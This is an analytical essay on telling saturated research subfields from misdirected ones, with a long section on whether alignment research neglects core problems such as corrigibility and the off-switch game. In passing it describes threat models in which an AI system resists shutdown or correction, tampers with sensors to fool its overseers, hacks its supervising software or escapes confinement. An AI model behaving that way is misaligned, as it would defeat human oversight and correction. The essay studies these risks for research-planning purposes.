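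| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are complex and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence could hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Agents with very different goals would all seek power and self-preservation | 8 |
| A confined system might escape | 8 |
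| Corrigibility is hard to maintain | 6 |
| Safe plans might be too complex for people to check | 0 |

An AI system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it, retrain it or shut it down. This may be difficult because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off or changed, which would stop it from pursuing that goal. The review links four times as many agendas to specifying human values as to corrigibility, which might suggest that researchers neglect corrigibility.

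But agendas vary widely in size. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time workers "in some sense" are training models to behave better by adjusting them in response to their outputs, and that only 10 to 50 are working on unlearning. Publication counts are also a poor guide to staff numbers. The review's page on *Pragmatic interpretability* gives an estimate of 30 to 60 people and lists three outputs, while the full list of agendas shows 44 outputs for sparse coding, the area that includes sparse autoencoders. If the six corrigibility agendas had 30 people each and the 24 on human values had five each, corrigibility would have 180 people and human values 120.

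The number of agendas also depends on where the reviewers draw the boundaries, so it can rise without any increase in the number of researchers. The 2024 edition had a single entry for model evaluations, with more than 100 people and no link to any of the core problems. The 2025 edition divides evaluations into 12 agendas.

The links between agendas and problems are uncertain too. The review's *Methodology* page describes them as a "best guess" about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded. Unlearning is linked to three problems. One of them, that AI systems with humanlike goals may still be dangerous, is linked to only three agendas in the review. Most unlearning methods fail after a little further training, so success is a large assumption. In a comment on the 2024 edition, the leader of one small agenda rejected the problem the reviewers had linked to his work and corrected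 their estimate of 1–10 staff to about two.

The reviewers acknowledge that they spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and mostly found work that was already easy to write up as a paper. Their coverage is therefore weakest for early, unclear work on hard problems. A commenter from AE Studio, which has its own section in the review, also reported that its three listed outputs had invented titles, although the links led to real work.

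Estimates of how neglected a problem is can differ widely, as they do for corrigibility. The review lists six agendas for it, but Max Harms, who proposes training AI systems with corrigibility as their only goal, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that effectively nobody works on it full-time. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes a hope about corrigibility as the motivation for much of the work on current models. Developers improve a system by testing it and fixing what they find, which becomes much harder if the system interferes. On that view, many people depend on corrigibility even though few study it directly.

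Counting people would come closer to measuring effort. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* tries this, though one reader thought it had missed dozens of organisations. Even with a complete headcount, someone would have to decide which problem each person's work addresses, and alignment researchers disagree sharply about that.

### The case that researchers avoid the core

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth offers a psychological explanation as well as the selection process that drives out people like Alice. Carol is studying how to elicit latent knowledge when she realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check its answers. People might then never notice that anything was wrong, and training based on the sensors would teach the system the wrong lesson. She briefly wonders whether a method could work without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to begin and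 returns to an easier problem. Wentworth calls this "flinching away".

Afterwards, Carol may say that the easier version is useful progress, or that it will help align near-term systems that can then solve the rest. Wentworth treats these as rationalisations. But a researcher who had thought carefully about the hard problem and rightly judged the easier work more useful would say the same. Wentworth leaves it to other posts to argue that the easier work is useless.

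Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett's *PSA* (June 2026) claims that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. Its short list of those who do includes parts of Google DeepMind, a new organisation called Sequent, some individuals, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on a theoretical approach. It classes most other safety work as indirect, including capability evaluations, policy and *control*, which aims to get useful work safely from systems that may be misaligned.

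They later softened the post, calling its original title "unnecessarily provocative" and admitting they had no firm view on where to draw the line. They also said that they weren't calling the indirect work a mistake and that neither of them works on alignment in the narrow sense.

Sequent is a nonprofit whose founders include Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. In its founding statement, also from June 2026, it argues that safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. The founders want theoretical reasons to expect that AI systems that behave well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody can test safely. They say no large organisation is devoted to alignment theory, and they plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

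The founders know the field well, but a new organisation seeking money and staff has an interest in describing a gap it could fill. They also criticise AI companies rather than the whole field, and they praise several smaller groups that work on theory.

### Whether work on current models builds towards the core

Many of the replies to Nguyen and Barnett rejected their way of counting. One commenter estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, including research on supervision, honesty and how models generalise from their training. The commenter argued that methods for today's systems would probably remain useful as systems improve, and could help align slightly superhuman ones, which might then help with their successors. Another asked why ARC's speculative attempt to explain neural networks should count when work that builds on existing interpretability methods doesn't.

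Another person suggested two reasons for the stricter count. Methods that work on current models may reveal little about superintelligent ones, and researchers who try to align current models will naturally find solutions that depend on the models being weak. For example, a solution might rely on people checking the model's answers, which they may not be able to do for a much stronger model.

As with optimisers, the question is whether a gain persists as models grow. NVIDIA's researchers could find out by training a larger model, but nobody can yet test an alignment method on a superintelligence, and one commenter thought the experiment might kill everyone. They admitted that theory developed without experiments has a poor record, but preferred a method that probably won't work to one that could be fatal.

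Others cited historical cases in which trial and error succeeded before there was a theory to explain the results. Steam engines came about a century before thermodynamics, and canning about 50 years before germ theory. The standard counterexample is general relativity, which Einstein developed largely from abstract principles. One reply was that someone who understands germs might think of boiling the can on the first attempt, whereas someone without a theory needs many attempts. The historical examples therefore favour trial and error only where people can survive the errors, and the two sides disagree about whether that is true of alignment.

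Researchers could test whether an alignment method keeps working over several generations of models without being redesigned. Success wouldn't prove that the method would work on a superintelligence, but repeated failure would be strong evidence against the claim that current work builds towards solving the core problem.

### Whether anyone could make progress on it

The core may also be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it. A later review of *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that much of what Wentworth criticises is "correct prioritization by tractability". If so, the effort isn't misdirected, because people who moved to the hard problem would mostly repeat Alice's experience.

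Wentworth answers that some people, especially physicists, do see ways to begin, and that the field has recruited too many students without enough technical training. He puts the necessary level at roughly a physics doctorate plus some research experience. He bases this on his own impressions of the people he has met. The reviewer replied that the post was wrong about the technical background of people on MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

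There is some evidence of progress on formal versions of the core problems. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi presents what he calls the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the "off-switch game", a simple model in which an AI system can either let a person turn it off or stop them from doing so. The agent has five separate objectives in strict order of priority, including deferring to people, keeping the switch available and telling the truth. The proofs cover some settings with many steps and incomplete information. They assume the agent has these objectives, and training a neural network to have them is a further problem.

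Researchers may also find a way around a core difficulty. According to a report on the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, Yoshua Bengio proposes an AI system that makes predictions without pursuing goals. Its training data would present verified facts in one form and mere claims in another, so that the system learns to distinguish them. The report acknowledges that this doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge but considers it enough for safety. If that were right, researchers could achieve safety without solving that problem, so it wouldn't be a core difficulty.

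Tractability also depends on the budget. Sequent hopes to raise $100–150 million at first, 10 to 15 times the budget in the 2025 survey's question. Its founders know of no single approach that is very likely to succeed, so they plan to try several and share ideas between them. If a well-funded group of experienced theorists also makes no progress, the tractability objection will look much stronger, but if it succeeds, the survey's small budget and short deadline may explain the low scores.

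Selection can also bias specialists' opinions about tractability. People who find a problem hopeless tend to leave it, so those who still call themselves experts on it may be unusually optimistic, while people who never tried to solve it may be too pessimistic. The average of eight ratings doesn't show which group the raters came from.

### Different ideas of what the core is

Experts disagree partly because they use the word "alignment" for different things. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals. *Task reliability* means a system does what its developers or users want. *Social judiciousness* means it doesn't cause or worsen harmful trends in society, such as discrimination. *Takeover avoidance* means a very capable system doesn't pursue goals that conflict with human interests.

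These ideals can lead to opposite choices. A model that invents fewer facts is more reliable and spreads less misinformation, so it is better by the first two standards. Someone worried about takeover might object that it is also more competent, and therefore more dangerous if its goals are wrong. A survey of all three groups about the core of alignment could find no overall agreement even if each group was unanimous.

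People who care mainly about takeover also disagree. A commenter on Nguyen and Barnett's post distinguished methods that should work at any level of capability from methods that only need to work on the earliest superintelligent systems. Methods of the second kind could be much easier to find, and might be enough if those systems had time to work out how to align their successors. A researcher looking for such methods has less reason to regard current work as a distraction.

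The two sides disagree more about how to describe the facts than about the facts themselves. The commenter who counted a few hundred alignment researchers also thinks the field underrates foundational work and methods that would work at any scale, so it is fairly well established that few people work on such methods. That would be misdirected effort only if current work carried over poorly to stronger systems and extra researchers could make progress on the foundations. There is little evidence on either point.

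### Asking better questions

A future survey could ask respondents to name the most important unsolved difficulty, and the goal it obstructs, before they see any list. The goal would show which ideal of alignment they have in mind. An open question would also make it easier to name unlisted problems, because a list taken from published papers favours problems that people already write about.

Asking first and explaining later has a precedent in *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 46 people who work on language technology. To avoid swaying the answers, it asked for first impressions of how well current models did on various tasks before raising questions about definitions and benchmarks. Respondents disagreed about how clearly the field defined its tasks. For sentiment analysis (judging the attitude a text expresses), ratings of clarity ran from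 2 to 6 on a six-point scale. If respondents can't agree on whether that task has a clear definition, an alignment survey shouldn't assume that everyone understands "the core" the same way.

Respondents should then estimate how many people already work on the difficulty and choose a reason why there aren't more. A funder should respond differently to a lack of money, a lack of skilled people, and researchers not knowing where to begin.

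Outsiders could help to correct for specialists' attachment to their own areas, but many would first need an introduction to the field's concepts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics outside AI safety. Of these, 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", and 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with different goals would seek similar means, such as power.

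Explaining these ideas to outsiders could influence their answers, which an open question is meant to avoid. The survey could ask them twice, before and after a short neutral explanation, and publish both sets of answers. Field similarly had people rate nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. One passage didn't mention catastrophic risk, so it served as a comparison. The most useful outsiders would probably come from neighbouring fields, such as cryptography or statistics, because they could judge a technical problem and wouldn't need a grant to work on it.

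Finally, respondents should say what result would change their minds. Someone who thinks current work builds towards the core might name a safety method failing on each new generation of models. Someone who thinks eliciting latent knowledge is neglected but approachable might agree to reconsider if five experienced teams worked on it for two years without a partial result. These answers would show which positions no evidence could change, and would let others check the remaining positions against later results.

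None of these surveys shows that any of the steps improves judgement. Subramonian and colleagues didn't compare their order of questions with the reverse. Field's design can measure whether a passage changed people's opinions, but not whether it made them more accurate. An organiser could easily test the first step by showing the list to half of the respondents, chosen at random, before the open question and to the others afterwards. If the first group mostly repeated items from the list, the list would be shaping the answers. To find out which group was right, someone would have to wait years and compare the predictions with what happened.

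The 2025 survey can already be roughly checked this way, because it closed before several of the results on unlearning and sparse autoencoders came out. Respondents gave the area that includes unlearning 3.00 for both importance and tractability, and gave the area that includes filtering training data 4.00 and 3.50. They gave 4.38 and 4.00 to checking whether interpretability methods are valid, but only 3.43 and 3.17 to analysing features and circuits, where they disagreed more than on almost any other area. Later experiments mostly supported these preferences.

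That is encouraging, but only four or five people rated unlearning and data filtering, and some of them may already have known of the early negative results. Respondents were also less keen on another area that involved limiting dangerous abilities during pretraining, which scored 3.60 and 2.80. And they were judging methods. Experts on matrix multiplication also judged their method accurately, yet many expected ω to be 2 until a proof in November 2026 showed that it is 9/4.

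## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Alignment researchers had to rely mainly on expert judgement, while researchers in the other six cases could run harder tests, compare small models with large ones or prove theorems. The table shows what each signal indicated, the diagnosis it suggested and what people have learned since. Entries in the last column begin with "Unknown" or "Partly known" where the answer is still open.

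| Case | Harder or fairer tests | Adaptive evaluations | Larger scale | Experts | Diagnosis suggested | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences for image classifiers | Most gains vanished, but adversarial training held up | Share rose steeply by 2020, while defences kept failing | More computing helps, at a rising cost | No survey | Misdirected effort | Known: adversarial training kept improving |
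| Unlearning in language models | At most 37% of the gain survived further training on TOFU | No count | No test at frontier scale | Rated it below filtering the training data | Misdirected effort | Partly known: filtering works better for hazardous topics, but deletion on request is unsolved |
| AI safety benchmarks | High TruthfulQA scores, mixed results on honesty | No count | About half of the benchmarks rise with capability | No survey | Saturation for misconceptions, faulty measure for honesty | Partly known: newer models show a similar pattern, but the trend in honesty is unclear |
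| Optimisers | Claimed 2× speedups shrank to 1.4× or less | Doesn't apply | Speedup fell from 1.4× to 1.1× | No survey, but large developers adopted Muon | Little left to gain at scale | Partly known: 1.4× persisted with better settings, but nobody outside the largest developers can check frontier scale |
| Sparse autoencoders | Lost to simple probes | Doesn't apply | No clear evidence | Divided | Exhausted method for known concepts | Unknown: no agreed replacement |
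| Matrix multiplication | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Wanted a new method, but many expected ω = 2 | Exhausted method, confirmed in part by a barrier result | Known: a new method reached 9/4, and a proof then closed the question |
| Core of alignment | No test for superhuman systems | Doesn't apply yet | No test yet | Several name the same difficulties | Misdirected effort, if more people could make progress | Unknown |

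### What settled the cases with answers

When researchers could tell whether a problem was exhausted or their effort was misdirected, it was mostly because an alternative did much better than the usual work. Adversarial training passed tests that gradient masking failed. Models trained on filtered data withstood further training that undid unlearning, and untwisting beat every version of the laser method. Each alternative showed that a large gain had been possible all along, which signals from existing papers could only suggest.

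The open cases have no such alternative. Nobody has shown that another method is clearly better than sparse autoencoders at finding unexpected concepts, or that one approach to alignment works on a superhuman system and another doesn't.

The cases also differ in whether anyone knows what success would look like. Unlearning researchers can compare their results with a retrained model, and researchers on image classifiers can compare theirs with human accuracy. Interpretability researchers have no similar reference for what a complete explanation of a network would be.

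### What each signal can distinguish

A poor result on a stress test is evidence against saturation only if a better result is possible. On TOFU, the retrained model shows that one is. With such a reference, a stress test is the best of the signals for distinguishing saturation from misdirected effort, but it can't distinguish misdirected effort from an exhausted method.

Baseline audits mostly reveal a faulty measure of progress. The discovery that researchers had tuned AdamW badly showed that earlier progress was smaller than it seemed, but not how much faster training could become. The share of evaluations that are adaptive shows only how hard people have looked for failures. A correlation between safety scores and general capability is similarly ambiguous, since either general progress is also solving the safety problem or the test measures something other than safety.

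Even when people say a measure is faulty, they may be disagreeing about the goal. Subramonian and colleagues distinguish disputes over what a task is from disputes over how well a benchmark measures it. SNLI, for instance, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, using sentences from a single genre. Other researchers built a replacement because they thought the task should cover several genres. Respondents to Subramonian and colleagues' survey thought machine translation was a fairly well-defined task but had a low opinion of its scoring methods. A better benchmark can resolve the dispute about translation scores, but people who want different things from a task will keep disagreeing about its benchmarks.

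The shrinking speedup of Muon as models grew and the decades of tiny improvements in matrix multiplication were both false signs of an exhausted problem. Each measurement was accurate for one method under particular conditions, but it would have been a mistake to apply it to the whole problem.

The checks differ widely in the money, skill and access they require. Anyone with access to a model can put two questions in one prompt, and a few steps of further training can cost less than $100, but only the developer of a commercial model can make a retrained model for comparison. Adaptive evaluations need people skilled at breaking systems, while two careful readers can count how many papers include such an evaluation. A university group can audit optimisers on small models, but only the largest developers can repeat the comparison at frontier scale. Surveys cost little, but they depend on specialists'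 willingness to take part, and most of those invited to the 2025 survey didn't.

### Combining the signals with Bayes' rule

Several weak signals can make a strong case together, and *Bayes' rule* shows how strong. It begins with the *prior odds*, which express how likely one explanation is compared with another before any evidence comes in. Each piece of evidence has a *likelihood ratio*, which is how often it occurs when one explanation is true, divided by how often it occurs when the other is true. The rule is

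new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 of 400 stalled subfields have misdirected effort and the other 200 are saturated, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that benchmark gains transfer poorly to a stress test in 160 of the misdirected subfields (80%) and 40 of the saturated ones (20%), which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If all you know about a subfield is that its gains transfer poorly, the odds that it is misdirected are 160 to 40, or 4 to 1.

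Now suppose that few papers include adaptive evaluations in 80 of those 160 misdirected subfields and 10 of those 40 saturated ones. The likelihood ratio is 50% / 25% = 2, and the odds become 8 to 1. Finally, suppose experts name the same untouched difficulty in 60 of the remaining 80 and 5 of the remaining 10. This ratio is 75% / 50% = 1.5, so the final odds are

1 × 4 × 2 × 1.5 = 12 to 1

and the probability of misdirected effort is 60/65, or 92%.

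The multiplication works only if each ratio holds among subfields that already show the earlier signals. Poor transfer and a lack of adaptive work can easily have one cause, weak testing, because researchers who never try to break their methods will publish methods that break. Someone who already knows about the poor transfer might then learn nothing more from the lack of adaptive work. Counting only the larger of the two ratios gives

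1 × 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1

or 86%. The chance of being wrong has nearly doubled, from 8% to 14%. If the two signals overlap only partly, the right answer will usually be somewhere in between.

The starting odds matter too. A funder who began by thinking saturation four times as likely as misdirected effort would, after counting all three signals in full, end at 12 to 4 in favor of misdirected effort, or 75%.

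A bigger problem is that the calculation allows only two explanations. If we added 200 imaginary subfields whose method is exhausted, and they showed each signal as often as the misdirected ones do, 60 of them would also show all three. The probability of misdirected effort would then be 60/125, or 48%, and the probability of saturation would fall to 4%. The signals would still be good evidence that the problem can yield more results, but the funder wouldn't know whether to move researchers to another part of it or look for a new technique.

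### Cases chosen with hindsight

The likelihood ratios would be better if they came from real subfields, but these seven cases are a poor source. Most are well known because somebody found something wrong. A re-test that breaks a dozen defences attracts more attention than one that confirms them, so poor transfer will look common among famous cases even if it is rare elsewhere.

The cases also include only two possible examples of saturation. The exponent of matrix multiplication has been settled only since November 2026, and factual misconceptions are a narrow problem. Two examples are too few to estimate how often a signal appears in saturated subfields, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If someone found ten saturated subfields and saw poor transfer in two, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share would run from about 6% to 51%. Even if we knew that exactly 80% of misdirected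 subfields show poor transfer, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 14.

The evidence also looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. In September 2025 there was good reason to think the advantage of matrix-based optimisers was fading, but anyone who concluded this would have had to reconsider three months later.

A fair test would select subfields by a fixed rule, such as a random draw from a conference's list of topics. Forecasters would record the signals for each subfield and the probability that its effort is misdirected, then wait perhaps five years. The Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, could show whether they were counting related signals twice. In cases like the invented example, a forecaster who says 92% would score better than one who says 86% only if more than about 89% of such subfields had misdirected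 effort.

The outcomes would be hard to judge, because a neglected subfield will look just like a saturated one if nobody tries another approach for five years. Funders could avoid this by paying some researchers to work on the neglected part in a random half of the subfields. This would be slow and expensive, but it would measure the best gain directly.

The hindsight objection is therefore a good reason to distrust any precise probability drawn from these signals. It applies less to individual findings, such as the failure of a particular defence, because other researchers can replicate them however famous the case is.

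### What happens when money depends on the signals

A funder who rewards a signal gives researchers a reason to produce it, as happened with adaptive evaluations once reviewers came to expect them.

If a funder cut money for saturated subfields and protected those with misdirected effort, researchers in a saturated subfield would benefit from looking misdirected. The easiest way would be to say in a survey that their subfield has a central difficulty that has been neglected, and many would sincerely believe it. If experts in saturated subfields named such a difficulty as often as those in misdirected ones, the likelihood ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.0. The odds in the invented example would fall from 12:1 to 8:1, or from 6:1 to 4:1 on the cautious count.

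Stress tests are harder to fake, but researchers can choose which ones to report, and that choice can affect which model comes first. Dehghani and colleagues compared more than 55 language models on every combination of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight tasks. Across the 70 combinations, six different models came first. They also describe areas, such as product recommendation, where researchers have no agreed benchmarks and can choose an experiment that suits their model.

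Funders can make this harder by having outsiders design the stress test after the methods are final, and by selecting the papers at random. They shouldn't pay testers for each failure, because that would bias the testers too. Outside testing also needs scarce experts, so a funder could test a few subfields at a time rather than its whole portfolio every year.

The objection applies most strongly to a fixed formula that sets budgets from signals. It hardly applies to a student who uses the same signals to choose a topic, because nobody has a reason to mislead one student.

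### Whether large fields slow down for social reasons

The signals also depend on researchers noticing when somebody has a better idea. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this stops happening when a field publishes too many papers. Readers who can't keep up judge each new paper by how it relates to famous ones, so authors write papers that fit with those. New ideas also compete for attention, and none holds it long enough to spread. A field could then stall even though good ideas were already in print.

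Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021) summarises two better-known explanations of slow science, that scientists have already made the easy discoveries and that newcomers have more to learn. Only the first resembles saturation. If Chu and Evans are right, a funder who added researchers to a crowded field might slow it further.

They analysed about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, in 241 subjects, and compared years in which a subject published few papers with years in which it published many. Their results included:

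- **A more stable list of famous papers.** The ranking of a subject's 50 most-cited papers had a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking when the subject published 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 when it published 100,000.
- **More citations for the leaders.** In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the subject published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% at 100,000.
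- **No gradual rise for newcomers.** Among papers from 1980 that ever reached their subject's top 0.1%, the typical time to get there was nine years in a subject with 1,000 papers a year and under a year in one with 100,000. Slow word of mouth no longer seemed to work.

Fields also get older as they grow, so age could explain some of this. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compare each subject with itself and control for the calendar year. In that analysis, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. In the headline figures, the correlation rises by 0.49 over a hundredfold increase, or roughly 0.25 per tenfold increase. More than half of that rise therefore seems to come from the passage of time or from differences between subjects. Chu and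 Evans accept that they can't rule out other causes.

There is evidence that crowding changes individual behaviour. When electrical engineering was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1%. So the shift isn't just the result of new researchers replacing old ones.

Two of their six predictions depend on the *disruption index*, which has since become the subject of a fierce dispute. For a given paper, it is

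D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. The idea is that a truly new paper makes people stop citing what came before. Chu and Evans found that 49% of papers had a positive score in subjects with 1,000 papers a year, but only 13% at 100,000. The share of papers in the most disruptive 5% fell from 8.8% to 0.6%.

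*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) shows that the index can fall even if papers remain equally original. Reference lists have become much longer. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. As lists lengthen, c grows and pushes D towards zero. For example, a paper with a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0 scores 0.33. If 97 other papers cite its references but not the paper itself, it scores 0.01, which is below the threshold of 0.0256 that Chu and Evans used for the most disruptive 5%.

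This directly weakens the drop from 8.8% to 0.6% as evidence. It matters less for the share of positive scores, because c can't change whether D is above zero. But Petersen and colleagues point out that other habits, such as citing one's own earlier work, can raise b and make scores negative.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index altogether. Using another team's data, they calculate that Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. They think differences in whom researchers cite are a more likely explanation than a wave of breakthroughs.

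A separate argument is about a 2023 paper in which Park, Leahey and Funk used the index to claim that science as a whole has become less disruptive. In August 2026, Vincent Holst and colleagues replied that databases were missing the references of many older papers, which gave those papers the maximum score of 1. They checked a random sample of papers with no listed references and found that 93% did have some, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. Holst's university, Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), reports that almost all of the decline disappears once this error is corrected. INSEAD, Park's business school, reports that a large decline remains even with the critics' data and statistical model.

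That dispute is about change over time, not field size. But small fields are more common in the early years, so missing references could also exaggerate Chu and Evans's results.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some don't use citations, including one that compared the features of car models. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the inventory, so it isn't neutral. One listed study found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, while the field was growing quickly. If the disruption index measures anything meaningful, this result is evidence against the claim that growth alone holds back new ideas.

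The findings about famous papers don't depend on the index. Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024), in *The Gerontocratization of Science*, used a different database and also found that lists of the 50 most-cited papers have become more stable. They reproduced the ageing of the most-cited papers in a simple model where papers gain citations through chance discovery and existing popularity while the literature grows exponentially. This supports the link with growth, but also suggests the pattern could appear whether or not researchers are overlooking better ideas.

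A stable list of most-cited papers may not mean that research has stalled. Papers that describe useful methods gain citations whenever a field grows, and Chu and Evans's example from molecular biology is one of these, a 1976 method for measuring protein that has topped the subject's list every year since 1982. They concede that nobody could call molecular biology stagnant. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) rejects the idea that the most-cited papers in physics are mainly of this kind, since they include work on the blue LED.

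It is also unclear how far the results apply to a small subfield. Chu and Evans studied subjects as broad as electrical engineering, while a 2025 survey of unlearning covered just over 180 papers. The results could still apply, because researchers in a small subfield have to follow the rest of AI as well.

The objection does identify a real gap. If good ideas are in print but unread, stress tests of popular methods won't reveal them, and experts may not name them because they haven't read the papers either. A baseline audit could be adapted to look for them by running a random sample of a subfield's rarely cited methods against its famous ones, with equal tuning. If several of the obscure methods did as well or better, the subfield would be overlooking good methods, and its researchers might gain more from reading than from another year of new work.
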